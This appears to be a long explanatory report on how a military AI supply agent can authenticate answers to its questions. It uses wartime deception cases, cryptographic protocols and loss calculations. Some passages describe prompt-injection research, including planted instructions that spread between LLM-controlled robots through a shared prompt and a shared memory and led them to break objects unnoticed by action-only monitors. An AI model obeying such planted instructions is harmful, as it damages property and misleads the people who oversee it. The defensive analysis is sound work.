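An agent that can halt should tolerate fewer forged answers. Suppose it can hold the trucks until the next slot, at a loss of 20, while headquarters settles the matter by a safer route. The expected loss from asking over the doubtful link must then also be below 20, which requires the share of forged answers, f, to be below 0.10 however uncertain the agent is.

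| Probability that the leading reading is right | Expected loss from acting | Asking beats acting if f is below | Asking beats both acting and halting if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | Never | Never |
| 0.85 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Designers can estimate f by multiplying the chance that the enemy tampers with an answer by the chance that the agent obeys the altered answer. The agent will probably obey a plain false answer almost every time, so at p = 0.85 the army can tolerate tampering with about one answer in twenty.

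The ASPI rates give a rough idea of the second number for an extra instruction that does equal damage. An agent built on Gemini-3-Flash should stop asking if the enemy tampers with more than about one reply in seven. With Claude Opus 4.7 and the question tool, asking would still be worthwhile even if the enemy tampered with every reply. If the same model receives replies as user messages, the limit is about one in twelve. A real enemy might do better, because the rates come from office tasks and attacks that did not adapt.

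The agent can also use its own estimate to judge which answers to doubt. Suppose f is 0.02 and forged answers always name the wrong crossing. At p = 0.85, the commander means north in 85 cases out of 100 and south in 15. The agent would receive about 14.7 genuine answers of "south" and 1.7 forged ones, so about 10 per cent of the "south" answers are false, compared with less than 0.5 per cent of the "north" answers. Following an unexpected "south" therefore has an expected loss of about 10.4, slightly more than the loss of 10 from asking again by a route the enemy doesn't control.

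This check is weaker if the enemy has already created ambiguity. If false reports have lowered p to 0.50, the agent estimates only a 2 per cent chance that "south" is false, so it has little reason to ask again.

### Operation Corona

Forged orders are much older than AI agents. In 1943, German ground controllers used voice radio to direct night fighters towards British bombers. In Operation Corona, the Royal Air Force tried to give the German pilots false orders from England. Many of the speakers were German Jews who had fled to Britain and spoke German without a foreign accent, according to the Secret WW2 Learning Network's *Operation Corona*.

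Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* describes how listeners at RAF Kingsdown, in Kent, waited for a German controller to come on the air and noted the frequency. Engineers at Rugby then had less than two minutes to tune a transmitter to it. They first sent a weak signal so that another station could check the frequency, then switched to high power when Kingsdown was ready. The signal was strong enough for the pilots to mistake it for their own controllers'. The RAF first used Corona during a raid on Kassel on the night of 22 October 1943, and used it for every raid from 3 November. Southern Methodist University's page *Operation Corona* says it continued until May 1945.

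Peggy West served in the RAF's radio listening service, which had spent years learning the Luftwaffe's call signs, code words and habits. In *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)*, she recalls that British speakers posing as German controllers warned of fog to make aircraft land, contradicted genuine orders, and sometimes read poetry or relayed Hitler's speeches. During a raid on Kassel, one of them told the German pilots to ignore the Englishman who was trying to confuse them. When the real controller lost his temper and swore, the British speaker announced that the Englishman was now swearing.

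The Luftwaffe responded by replacing its male controllers with women. According to West, German defences had shot down a bomber carrying jamming equipment and a German-speaking operator, and the Luftwaffe concluded that the false voices came from such aircraft. It correctly believed that the RAF would not send women on raids over Germany. But the speakers were on the ground in England, and the RAF, expecting the change, had German-speaking women ready.

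In effect, the Luftwaffe had used a woman's voice to test whether an order was genuine, and the test failed because the enemy could pass it too. A voice that sounds right, on the right frequency and at the expected moment, does not prove that an order is genuine.

How much Corona helped is unknown. The Royal Air Force Historical Society (2003) puts the RAF's losses in the Battle of Berlin at about 600 aircraft between November 1943 and March 1944, when Corona was in regular use. Corona's effect can't be isolated from these losses because the RAF was also using several other kinds of jamming and deception. But the false controllers could still cause delay without convincing every pilot, because a pilot who knew that one of two voices was lying had to work out which. Similarly, if the supply agent receives "north" and "south" in the same officer's name, it has lost time and may be no more certain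 than before it asked.

### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software can imitate a particular person from a recording, so an enemy no longer has to recruit someone with the right voice. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that needed only three seconds of speech. In mid-2025, someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers with AI-generated messages and left voicemails for some of the people targeted. A US official said the attempts had failed. Officers speak on the radio every day, so an enemy who can listen to an unprotected link can collect the recordings it needs.

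Voice cloning may matter less for deceiving the agent than for deceiving the staff. If software turns speech into text before it reaches the model, the model receives only the words, so anyone who gets onto the link and speaks clearly can give a forged answer. The logistics officer, however, hears the voice and might accept a false decision from someone who sounds exactly like the commander. The link needs a check based on something the enemy doesn't have, such as a secret cryptographic key, to distinguish the commander from a good imitation.

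### False instructions passed between agents

A forged answer can also affect agents that never asked a question. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied how false instructions spread between cooperating robots in a simulated kitchen. The small model GPT-4o-mini controlled all the robots, which had to put food in a fridge. The false instructions told them to break a mug and an egg. These instructions usually reached a robot as text in its surroundings, such as a printed notice, rather than as an answer to a question, so the study is relevant to how a deception spreads after one agent has accepted it.

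In the standard design, software put every robot's observations into a single prompt, and the model chose all the robots' actions together. When the researchers planted the instruction only in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out harmful actions in all five runs, but the first never did when they planted it only in the second's. With three robots, the second and third each acted on an instruction planted in the first robot's observations in three of five runs. The first and second never acted on one planted in the third's.

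Nagaraja and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from the order of the prompt, because the model chose the first robot's action before it reached the second robot's text. But a language model reads the whole prompt before it writes any action. The model may instead have tended to assign harmful work to a later robot. When both robots received the instruction as text in their surroundings, the second averaged 7.2 harmful actions per run and the first averaged 2.4.

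Giving each robot its own call to the model helped. In a new set of runs, the second robot acted on the first robot's false instruction in three of five runs with a shared call, and in none of five with separate calls. These rates are rough because each design had only five runs. In an earlier set, the second robot had acted on the false instruction in all five runs with a shared call.

The robots still shared a memory, and a false warning written to fit the second robot's task reached it that way. The warning entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's stated reasoning in four. In one run, the second robot acted on the warning after finishing its assigned work.

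Thirty supply agents that share a log might be exposed in a similar way. If one accepts a forged reply of "south" and records it as the commander's decision, the others may treat the matter as settled and never ask. Their own records would contain neither a question nor a forged message. Merging their questions creates a more direct risk, because one forged reply could misdirect every convoy waiting for the answer.

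Such a deception can also be hard to trace. In 13 of the 30 runs with shared calls and more than one robot, the robots broke both objects and still put all the food in the fridge. When only the first robot had received the instruction, it mostly went on with its normal work while the second did most of the damage. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a monitor that tracks only actions would flag the second robot and miss the first, where the attack entered. They recommend tracing each harmful action back to the input that caused it.

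## How orders and answers are authenticated

Armies use secrets to tell a real commander from an impostor like those of Operation Corona. For voice radio, they hand out printed tables of letters in advance, and for data links, they use cryptographic keys. Either can protect the supply agent from a forged "south", but only if it authenticates the answer as well as the sender.

### Challenge and reply on voice radio

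In the US Army's voice procedure, the station that receives a call makes the first challenge, and a caller who wants authentication has to invite it. This rule makes it harder for an impostor to call one station after another and collect correct replies. The procedure is a paper form of challenge-response authentication, in which one side sends an unpredictable challenge that only someone with the right secret can answer.

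Both stations hold the same printed table. The challenger picks two letters at random. The other operator finds the row that starts with the first letter, moves along it to the second, and replies with the letter directly below. *Authentication Table*, a page from an Army training course, gives an example in which the challenge is "Charlie, X-ray" and the correct reply is "India". If the reply is wrong or takes longer than 15 seconds, the challenger picks a new pair of letters.

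An impostor who has no table and guesses one of 26 letters (some tables use only 25) has a 3.8 per cent chance of being right. That is barely low enough for the supply agent, because when p is 0.85, asking is worthwhile only if the enemy gets a false answer accepted less than 5 per cent of the time. A second try after a wrong reply raises the impostor's chance to 7.5 per cent. An impostor who makes one guess with each of thirty supply agents has a 69 per cent chance of fooling at least one. Requiring two correct replies in a row cuts the impostor's chance with each agent to one in 676, but it uses up the table twice as fast.

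A table also becomes less secure as the enemy overhears exchanges. Suppose the enemy has recorded 30 different challenges and their replies. The next random challenge has a 30 in 676 chance of being one of them. If the enemy guesses the reply when it isn't, the overall chance of success is about 8 per cent. Armies therefore replace tables often, and one type of sheet may be valid for only six hours.

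When the receiving stations can't reply, for example because they are under radio silence, the sender reads out the next unused pair of letters from a prepared list. Every station crosses that pair off and treats any later use of it as an attempted intrusion.

The Department of the Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) requires authentication on radios without secure devices. Operators must authenticate when they

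- suspect that the enemy is on the network
- receive a challenge, unless replying would break radio silence
- send orders that affect the tactical situation, such as a new location, target or frequency
- report contact with the enemy
- impose or lift radio silence, or transmit to a station that is keeping it
- cancel a message and the other station can't recognise them
- transmit for the first time, or after a long break
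- send a classified message unencrypted, with permission
- send a message without a reply from the station they called.

*Preventive Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques*, a chapter of an earlier field manual written when the Army was still introducing frequency-hopping radios, has almost the same list. On an unprotected link, the logistics officer's answer about the crossing would need authentication because it directs the trucks. The first message after a long spell of jamming would also need it.

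An operator can also check a doubtful message by calling the supposed sender back. In one case that Army instructors have used, a command post received a request to illuminate an area where one of its patrols was working, and did so. A few minutes later, someone requested high-explosive fire on the same place, calling it by its name in an alternate plan, and signed off before anyone could issue a challenge. The command post called the patrol, which had made neither request.

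### What the key, the nonce and the name prevent

Anderson's *Protocols*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes the electronic version in a compact notation. {X}K means the message X encrypted under the secret key K. N is a nonce, a value used only once. Suppose a fighter, F, wants to know whether an approaching bomber, B, is friendly. The exchange has two messages:

F → B: N

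B → F: {B, N}K

The fighter sends a fresh random number. The bomber adds its own name, encrypts both with a key that only friendly aircraft hold, and sends back the result. The fighter decrypts it and checks the name and the number.

Like the printed table, the key shuts out anyone who doesn't hold it, but only if it is hard to guess. A 128-bit key that a device derives from a 16-bit serial number has only 65,536 possible values. Researchers reported in 2020 that some Hyundai car keys had only 24 bits of randomness, or about 17 million possibilities, few enough for a computer to search quickly.

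The nonce prevents replay. Early remote car keys broadcast a fixed code, so thieves recorded it and played it back after the owner had left. Manufacturers responded by doubling the code's length from 16 to 32 bits. The longer code was harder to guess, but thieves could still record and replay it.

A nonce works only if the receiver can recognise one that has already been used. Anderson describes a prepayment electricity meter in South Africa that compared each code only with the one before it. A customer could buy two cheap codes and enter them alternately for ever. An agent with the same flaw would keep accepting two old answers if an enemy sent them alternately.

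For answers, this problem is easy to solve. The agent creates the nonce when it asks its question, so it only has to remember which questions are still open. Orders are harder because the agent doesn't ask for them. The commander's radio can number them, and the agent can reject any order whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. It has to allow gaps, because jamming may have blocked some orders. The counter also has to be long enough that it never restarts from zero. Anderson describes a car lock that a thief could defeat with six well-chosen codes because its 16-bit counter wraps round.

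Including the name in the reply prevents reflection attacks. Without it, the correct reply would be {N}K, so an enemy bomber could forward the fighter's challenge to the fighter's own wingman, F′, and return the wingman's reply as its own. With the name included, the wingman's reply is {F′, N}K, and the fighter can see that it didn't come from B. The fighter also has to recognise its own challenge if someone sends it back.

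If the correct reply, {N}K, arrives within 20 milliseconds, the fighter knows only that someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles, because a radio signal couldn't have made a longer round trip in that time.

### The MIG in the middle

A relay attack still works against {B, N}K. An enemy who can't answer a challenge passes it to someone who can, then passes the reply back.

Anderson's best-known example comes from the war in Angola and Namibia in the late 1980s. A South African Air Force officer told him that Cuban pilots had waited in their MIG fighters just north of the South African air defences until South African bombers attacked a target in Angola. The MIGs then flew openly towards Namibia. When the air defences challenged them, the MIGs relayed the challenges to Angolan batteries, which transmitted them to one of the South African bombers. The bomber's equipment answered automatically,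 and the batteries sent the replies back to the MIGs, which used them to get past the defences and bomb a camp.

After Anderson published the story, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency disputed it. He said the identification equipment didn't yet use cryptography and crews always switched it off over enemy territory, so any trick must have been simpler. Others have told Anderson that similar tricks mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. It is therefore doubtful that the events happened as Anderson described them, but the attack can work.

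Car thieves use the same method. Many cars unlock when the owner's key is close by, so one thief holds a relay near the front door of the house while another relay sits beside the car. Car thefts in the UK rose by 56 per cent in 2017, though relays account for only part of the rise. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the key's replies are genuine. The remedy is to measure the key's distance from the car. New radio chips time the signal precisely enough to place a key to within 10 centimetres. Modern military identification systems also use the direction and travel time of a signal to make relay attacks difficult.

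Distance matters much less to the supply agent than to an air defence battery. The battery uses a reply to work out where a friendly aircraft is, so a relayed reply misleads it. The supply agent needs the officer's decision, and an enemy who relays that decision unchanged to the trucks is helping the brigade.

A reply can deceive the agent if it proves that an officer is on the air but doesn't authenticate the words that follow. Suppose the agent receives a voice answer and issues the challenge "Charlie, X-ray". An impostor posing as the agent relays the challenge to the real officer, hears "India", and repeats it to the agent with the word "south". "India" would have been correct for either crossing. The 15-second limit doesn't prevent this, because the relay takes only a few seconds.

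Banks met the same problem when criminals built websites that relayed one-time passwords as customers typed them. The banks Anderson describes require a code to add a new payee, which the customer's device calculates from the payee's account number. A criminal who relays that code can't use it to pay someone else. The protection is partial because the calculation uses only the last four digits. Banks chose four because customers who must type dozens of digits make mistakes and give up.

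### Why the challenge needs proof too

In January 1944, the Allies learned from decrypted German messages that German forces were sending challenges to the identification equipment on Allied bombers and plotting the aircraft from its replies. This worked at twice the normal range of radar because the equipment replied with its own transmitter, which produced a stronger signal than a radar echo. Some experts wanted to abandon the system because one pilot in a formation of hundreds might forget to switch it off.

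More recent systems authenticate the challenge as well as the reply. Anderson describes a NATO system that sends a different encrypted 32-bit challenge with every signal, typically 250 times a second. The aircraft stays silent unless the challenge is valid. An enemy can still record valid challenges and send them again.

An agent that replies to every request for its status has the same weakness as those bombers, because each reply gives the enemy's direction finders another chance to locate the convoy. An agent that explains its doubts to anyone who claims to be headquarters gives away more. If it asks "North crossing or south crossing?", the enemy learns that the trucks haven't committed to either crossing and which two places to watch.

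The agent should therefore check a challenge before it transmits anything, and stay silent if the check fails. The officer should likewise authenticate questions before answering them, because an impostor posing as the supply agent could learn the plan by asking which crossing to use.

An enemy can detect an encrypted question even if he can't read it. The Department of the Army warns that the volume of radio traffic can reveal an operation even when the messages are secure. It limits transmissions to 20 seconds and prefers 15. An agent under radio silence shouldn't break it to ask about a crossing, just as a soldier shouldn't break it to answer a challenge.

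### Tying an answer to its question

The officer's device can tie an answer to its question by attaching a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the message and the secret key. The agent repeats the calculation, and if anyone has changed a word, the two values differ. Designers use these codes in addition to encryption because some kinds of encryption let an attacker alter a message without being able to read it.

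Suppose the agent's question number 417 is "May I use the south crossing?" and the officer agrees. The authentication code should cover six things:

code = MAC(K; officer, agent, 417, digest of the question, "yes", valid until 14:20)

MAC stands for the calculation and K for the key. The digest is a fixed-length fingerprint of the question. Changing one word of the question produces a different digest, and nobody can feasibly find another question with the same digest.

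Leaving out any of the six lets an enemy misuse a genuine reply, even though the enemy can't calculate any codes. The table assumes that headquarters and several units share one key.

| Missing from the code | How a genuine reply could mislead the agent |
|---|---|
| Sender | A clerk who holds the key but has no authority over routes replies "yes", and the enemy presents the reply as the officer's |
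| Recipient | A convoy of light fuel trucks asks the same question under the same number, and the enemy copies its "yes" to the heavy ammunition trucks |
| Question number | The officer says "yes", the agent asks again after a report of shelling, and the enemy replays the first answer in place of a "no" |
| Digest of the question | The enemy changes the question on its way to "May I wait at the depot?", and the officer's "yes" returns as permission to cross |
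| Chosen option | The officer says "no", and the enemy changes it to "yes" without affecting the code |
| Expiry time | The enemy records a "yes" while jamming it, then delivers it an hour later, when artillery can reach the bridge |

The expiry time prevents the delayed delivery described in the last row, which a nonce can't catch because the agent hasn't received the message before. The officer should set the expiry time according to how long the facts are likely to stay true. The agent can also stop accepting answers to its question after a set time, measured by its own clock.

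The digest should cover the list of options as well as the question. If the officer presses "1" to choose north but the agent's copy of the list has south first, an authentic answer sends the trucks south. A digest of the whole screen reveals the mismatch. It also helps distinguish new questions from old ones if the agent's software restarts and reuses question numbers.

The code also needs a label for its purpose. Anderson describes how a criminal website could ask customers to prove their age by signing a "random" challenge that is really an order for gold coins, which then carries the customer's genuine signature. An enemy could try the same trick on an officer whose device uses one key both to log on to a network and to answer agents. Using a different key for each job prevents this, as does including a fixed phrase in the code, such as "answer to a clarification question".

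A code calculated over the whole message also blocks one route for the attack that Sehwag and colleagues tested in office software. If an enemy on the radio link adds an instruction to a true answer, the code will no longer match the message. The code doesn't protect against text that enters the reply before the officer's device calculates it.

### Shared keys and digital signatures

Anyone who can check a shared-key code can also create one. If headquarters and thirty agents all hold the same key, any of the 31 devices can produce a valid "south" message in the officer's name. Giving each agent its own key shared with headquarters takes 30 keys, and a lost key then endangers only one convoy. If the agents also had to authenticate one another with a separate key for every pair, the brigade would need 465 keys in total.

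Headquarters doesn't have to store all of these keys. Anderson explains how some parking garages give each subscriber's token its own key by encrypting the token's serial number, T, under a master key, KM. The garage can recalculate the resulting key, {T}KM, when needed. A thief who takes a token apart learns only that token's key. But some car makers combined the serial number and the master key with exclusive-or, an operation that anyone can reverse, so a thief could rent one car and work out the key for any other car of that type.

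A stolen master key would also expose every convoy in the brigade at once. Volkswagen created the same kind of risk by using global master keys for millions of cars, and researchers found these keys in 23 models from the Volkswagen-Audi group.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The officer signs with a private key that never leaves the officer's device, and the agents check the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who captures a truck can't use the public key to forge the officer's signature. Signatures also help an inquiry establish whose key was used to approve a route, which a shared-key code can't do because either end could have produced it. If headquarters merges questions from 26 agents, one signed answer that names all 26 is enough.

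The drawback is size. The agent already knows its own name and the text of its question, so the reply needs only the officer's name, the question number, the option, the expiry time and the proof. Everything except the proof might take 72 bits. The table compares three kinds of proof on a slow link that carries 1,200 bits a second and, even after error correction, gets one bit in 10,000 wrong. Ed25519 is a widely used conventional signature. ML-DSA is a US standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and the table gives figures for its smallest version.

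| Proof | Size of proof | Time to send the reply | Chance that an error spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-key code | 128 bits | 0.2 seconds | 2 per cent |
| Ed25519 signature | 512 bits | 0.5 seconds | 6 per cent |
| ML-DSA signature | 19,360 bits | 16 seconds | 86 per cent |

Sending a one-word answer with an ML-DSA signature over this link would take longer than the 15 seconds the US Army prefers, and the message would usually arrive damaged. A faster link or stronger error correction would solve the problem.

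A brigade with poor links could combine signatures with shared-key codes. The officer's device can sign a new shared key for each convoy at the depot, where the connection is good. Short codes made with that key are then enough on the road. Because each convoy has its own key, losing one key doesn't endanger the other convoys.

### Who may answer, and for how long

A valid signature shows that the officer's key was used, but not that the officer may choose the crossing. The commander can delegate that decision in a second signed message, which might authorize the logistics officer's key for answers about the ammunition convoy's route until 18:00, but not for approving a change of cargo or passing the authority on. Before the trucks leave, the brigade loads the commander's public key into the agent. When an answer arrives, the agent checks the commander's signature on the delegation, the officer's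 code or signature on the answer, and whether the question falls within the limits. It can make these checks without contacting headquarters again.

If the logistics officer may delegate further, each new message should only narrow the authority, so that a lieutenant who receives it can't gain a power the officer never had. The same rule suits an agent that hands part of its work to another. The second agent should receive permission to book the bridge slot, for example, but not the first agent's key.

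*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes changes of authority in a formal model of civilian agents. At each step, the model has a set of authenticated sources, and a source can leave the set, for example when a user logs out. A separate map of permissions records which sources may access or influence which others. An agent satisfies "source authorization" if the instructions it follows come from sources that are authenticated at that step. Checking at each step suits the convoy, because an officer who could choose the crossing at 14:00 may have handed over to someone else by 14:10.

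Source authorization is one of four conditions in the framework. The other three are that the action serves the task, the user authorized the task, and information stays within the permitted limits. If the officer sent an authentic message telling the supply agent to copy out the brigade's personnel files, that order would meet the first condition but fail others.

The paper's running example is a cooking assistant that asks its user to choose a recipe. In the paper's model, the user's choice enters the agent's history as an observation, just as a tool's output does. Software therefore has to record the source of each observation. Otherwise, the history doesn't show whether an answer came from someone with the authority to give it.

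It is harder to establish which input the language model followed. Siu and colleagues define an ideal function that would identify it, but they don't claim that a perfect one can exist, since software has to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network. Their framework clarifies what a designer has to check, but it isn't a test of a working defence. Designers can avoid much of the difficulty when the question is closed. Ordinary software can verify the officer's answer, "north", and pass it straight to the route planner, so the model can't confuse it with a scout's report.

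Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it, because the news has to reach the agent. Headquarters can broadcast a list of cancelled keys, but a jammed agent won't receive it. An expiry time works without a link. If a delegation lasts six hours and the commander withdraws it at a random moment during a blackout, the agent goes on accepting the officer's answers for three hours on average. A one-hour delegation cuts that to 30 minutes, but it requires six times as many renewals, and any jamming that lasts more than an hour leaves the agent with nobody authorised to answer it. The same trade-off applies to how long each sheet of the printed tables stays valid.

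A commander can limit both problems by making permissions expire sooner when the stakes are higher. Permission to choose between two roads behind the front might last a day, and permission to send trucks over a contested bridge an hour.

### What authentication costs

There is some evidence that authentication works. According to Anderson, the US Defense Department announced in 2007 that its Common Access Card, the identity card staff use to log on, had cut network intrusions by 46 per cent in a year. The figure covers office networks and probably includes the effect of other changes, so it doesn't predict how much authentication would help a convoy.

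Software verifies a code in a fraction of a second, but a challenge and reply by voice might take the officer 15 seconds. Adding that to a three-minute answer cuts the officer's capacity from 20 questions an hour to about 18.5. With 15 questions arriving each hour, the simple queue model then gives a mean time to an answer of 17 minutes instead of 12. With 19 an hour, the queue grows without limit. A headquarters whose officer is already busy should therefore automate the check and keep the printed table for when the equipment fails.

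Keys get lost, and replacing them safely takes effort. When Anderson lost the key to a Mercedes, he had to show the dealer his passport and the car's papers, pay more than £200, and wait a week. A convoy can't wait a week, but an easy replacement procedure would also be easy for an impostor to use. Some military radios can receive a new key over the air, but headquarters still has to verify that it is sending the key to the right radio. If designers let the agent accept unchecked answers whenever its key fails, the enemy would have a reason to make the key fail.

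Coalition partners may lack suitable keys. If an allied battalion controls the south crossing, the supply agent may be unable to authenticate its report that the bridge is closed, even if the report is true. The brigade could issue the ally a key that works only for messages about that bridge, or send a liaison officer to verify the report in person and sign it, though reports would then have to wait in another queue for the officer. Sharing the brigade's main key would be quicker, but it would let every holder send messages in the commander's name.

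The check will also reject some genuine orders because of radio errors, an expired delegation or clock drift. If answers are valid for ten minutes and the convoy's clock is eleven minutes fast, the agent rejects them all. Jamming makes drift more likely where a clock depends on satellite signals.

Let f be the probability that a forgery would succeed without authentication, and r the probability that the check rejects a genuine answer. L is the loss from the wrong crossing, H the loss from halting without an answer, and c the cost of the extra delay. If the check stops every forgery and the agent halts after a rejection, authentication is worthwhile when

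fL > rH + c.

Suppose L is 100, H is 20 and the delay is negligible. If the check rejects one genuine answer in twenty, the expected loss from rejections is 1, so authentication is worthwhile if unprotected forgeries would succeed more than 1 per cent of the time. Checking by voice adds about five minutes to the wait in the busy headquarters. If a 12-minute delay causes a loss of 10, those five minutes add a loss of about 4 and raise the break-even rate to about 5 per cent. A voice check may not be worthwhile for a routine question about spare tyres, but it is easy to justify for a question about the brigade's last ammunition, because the enemy is far more likely to forge that answer.

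Authentication does nothing against jamming, and in one respect it helps the jammer. A person who hears "n–rth crossing" through interference can still understand it, but authentication software discards a message if even one bit has changed, so the enemy can stop an answer by damaging it without blocking it. Authentication does give the officer a wider choice of routes. The proof travels with the message, so the officer can send the same signed answer by cable, by another unit's radio or with a soldier on a motorcycle, and the agent can check it without trusting anyone who carried it.

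## Why an authentic answer can still be wrong

A valid authentication code proves that someone or something holding the right key produced the message, and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the sender is free, well informed or paying attention. If enemy soldiers seize the logistics officer and force a reply of "south", the officer's device attaches a correct code and the supply agent accepts the answer. The same happens if the officer is free but replies "south" after reading a forged report.

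### The Englandspiel

From 1942 to 1944, German counter-intelligence officers in the occupied Netherlands used captured radios, ciphers and operators to convince London that its agents there were still free. Historians call the affair the Englandspiel, or "England game".

The agents worked for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain had set up in 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance. They sent enciphered reports in Morse code, and each agent had security checks, which were prearranged features that marked a message as genuine. *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) describes two kinds, the bluff check and the true check. A captured agent could reveal the bluff check but had to keep the true check secret and leave it out of messages, so its absence meant that the Germans controlled the sender.

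Huub Lauwers, a radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941. His true security check was a deliberate mistake at letter 16 or a multiple of 16. The Germans arrested him on 6 March 1942. According to TracesOfWar's chronology *England game*, they already understood the cipher, partly because an operator they had caught in 1941 had kept old messages in both coded and plain form. Lauwers's instructions allowed him to transmit for his captors to stay alive, as long as he left out the true check. He told them his check was to write "stip" or "step" instead of "stop". Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of a German officer's memoir, says the Germans were ready to jam his signal at the first misplaced dot or dash.

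On 19 March, Lauwers sent the first message that the Germans had written. He used the right cipher and keyed the Morse himself, but the true check was missing. The receiving station noticed and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference. SOE dropped another agent on the night of 27 March, and Dutch collaborators were waiting for him.

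From May, SOE announced new agents' arrivals over the captured channels, so the Germans could meet them as they landed. Many agents brought another radio and cipher. Two who landed that month carried the transmitter and codes for a colleague who was already in prison. By the end of October, the Germans had 12 channels.

SOE even helped the Germans pass its own test. When they captured the operator Han Jordaan, he withheld his true check. London replied that he should teach another operator to use the checks and not forget his own. Jordaan was then more or less forced to give his check to the Germans. *SOE in France* (Bross, 1967) describes a similar case, in which headquarters asked a captured operator why he had forgotten his check and told him to include it in future.

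In June 1943, a message reached London that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. SOE investigated, but mainly doubted the source. At the end of August, two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison. They reached Switzerland in November and reported that the Germans controlled the whole network. But Hermann Giskes, the officer who wrote the false messages, had already used a captured channel to warn London that both men were now German spies. When they arrived in London in February 1944, the British interrogated them and later put them in Brixton prison.

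Giskes ended the deception with a mocking telegram. His memoir says he sent it on several circuits on 1 April 1944, but the CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a note on the German records, found it went out on one circuit at a time over several days. Becker and Becker count 51 captured SOE agents, and Braat (2018), in *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence*, counts 40. The Germans killed most of them, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp. TracesOfWar lists 570 containers of supplies and 75 transmitters among the losses, though the CIA note found that German sources disagree widely about the captured weapons.

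### Why London excused the missing checks

Becker and Becker reproduce the explanations that the British Foreign Office collected in 1949, for a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, of why SOE had not acted on missing security checks. The Foreign Office said that interference had garbled many messages from the Netherlands, so staff often couldn't tell whether a check was missing. It also said that many agents forgot their instructions, that SOE had learned in other countries not to treat a missing check as decisive, and that people who run agents resist the idea that the enemy has caught them. Lauwers contradicted part of this account when he testified that his training had heavily emphasised the checks as the way to signal capture.

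Frequent errors are a good reason to forgive one missing check, but not many in a row. Suppose the Germans control one operator in a hundred, and 30 per cent of messages from free operators arrive without a valid check. One missing check then raises the probability that an operator has been captured from 1 to only 3 per cent. Six in a row raise it to 93 per cent, if the errors are independent. But according to TracesOfWar, SOE investigated each missing check separately and never looked at the pattern over time.

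The excuse was particularly weak for Lauwers, whose 17 earlier messages had all included the correct check. An operator with a 30 per cent failure rate would send 17 correct checks in a row about once in 430 attempts. If Lauwers's failure rate was 5 per cent, two missing checks were enough to raise the probability that he had been captured to 80 per cent. A newly damaged radio could have caused several failures in a row, which would make these figures too high, but SOE still had good reason to investigate further before sending anyone else.

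When the Germans tried to use captured operators from Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also called MI6) in the same way, SIS noticed the missing checks and broke contact. Radio interference therefore can't fully explain SOE's failure. Part of the trouble was that SIS handled SOE's radio traffic until 1 June 1942, according to Gregory's *Communicating with the European Resistance*. The people who first noticed that Lauwers's check was missing had no power to stop SOE's flights. SOE was also under great pressure to produce results because rivals in London twice threatened its existence.

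Wolters (2003) argues instead in *Dossier Nordpol* that the British knew about the captures and deliberately sacrificed agents to mislead the Germans about Allied strategy. Becker and Becker reject this because it rests on unproven assumptions and ignores contrary evidence. The case for error is stronger, since SOE's other sections also missed signs that the Germans had captured their radios. Van der Mandele, who cites the official historian M. R. D. Foot on those cases, suggests that psychologists would call the problem tunnel vision.

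### A fixed consequence for a failed check

At SOE, someone who wanted the network to succeed decided what each missing check meant. An army shouldn't leave that decision to a busy operator. When an answer fails a security check, the agent's software should reject it and ask again by another route, or use its fallback if there is no other route. It should accept nothing more from that device until someone outside the sender's office has confirmed that the sender is safe. The operator shouldn't be able to override this rule.

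The software also shouldn't tell the sender which check failed. Jordaan's captors learned from SOE's reminder to him that something was missing from their messages, and they only had to make him supply it.

This strictness delays the convoy whenever an officer forgets a check. But SOE often blamed missing checks on interference, and modern authentication can rule that out. If a message's authentication code is valid, interference can't have deleted the security check, because any change to the message would have made the code fail. Software can therefore discard a damaged message as ordinary radio trouble and treat an intact message without its security check as a possible sign of capture.

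If headquarters suspects that the enemy has a convoy's key, it mustn't encrypt the replacement with the old key, or the enemy will get the new key too. SOE made a similar mistake when it sent new radios and codes to reception committees that the Germans controlled.

A tamper-resistant chip can stop the enemy from copying a key, but not from using a device that is already unlocked. Requiring a PIN for each important answer prevents this, but the enemy then has a reason to capture the officer as well as the device.

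### Duress codes

A duress code is a prearranged signal that looks normal to a captor but tells the receiver that someone is forcing the sender to cooperate. SOE agents signaled duress by leaving something out of a message, which made false alarms common because agents forget things and letters get lost in radio transmission. A signal that the sender has to add is much harder to produce by accident.

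For example, the officer's device could accept two PINs. The normal PIN would send an ordinary answer. The duress PIN would show the same screen and send a message of the same length, but with a warning hidden in the encrypted part. A captor who forced the officer to reveal both PINs wouldn't know which was which unless he had watched the officer log in earlier. If he guessed, he would have a one in two chance of sending the warning.

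The agent's reaction could still give the officer away. If the agent openly rejects the answer, the captor learns that it contained a warning and may punish the officer or try the other PIN. The agent should acknowledge the answer as usual, ignore it, and alert a different headquarters. The trucks could drive to the staging point and wait there, within reach of both crossings, which would look like ordinary slow progress for a while. Eventually, though, an enemy waiting at the south crossing will notice that no trucks have come.

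Software that reads answers can also miss a warning the sender has hidden in them. Lauwers said he had worked the word "caught" into the radio procedure around his messages. The British later burned the telegrams, so nobody can confirm this. TracesOfWar, drawing on the historian Loe de Jong, suggests that the decoders ignored the meaningless letters at the start and end of each message, where he had hidden another warning, and left them out of the copies they passed on.

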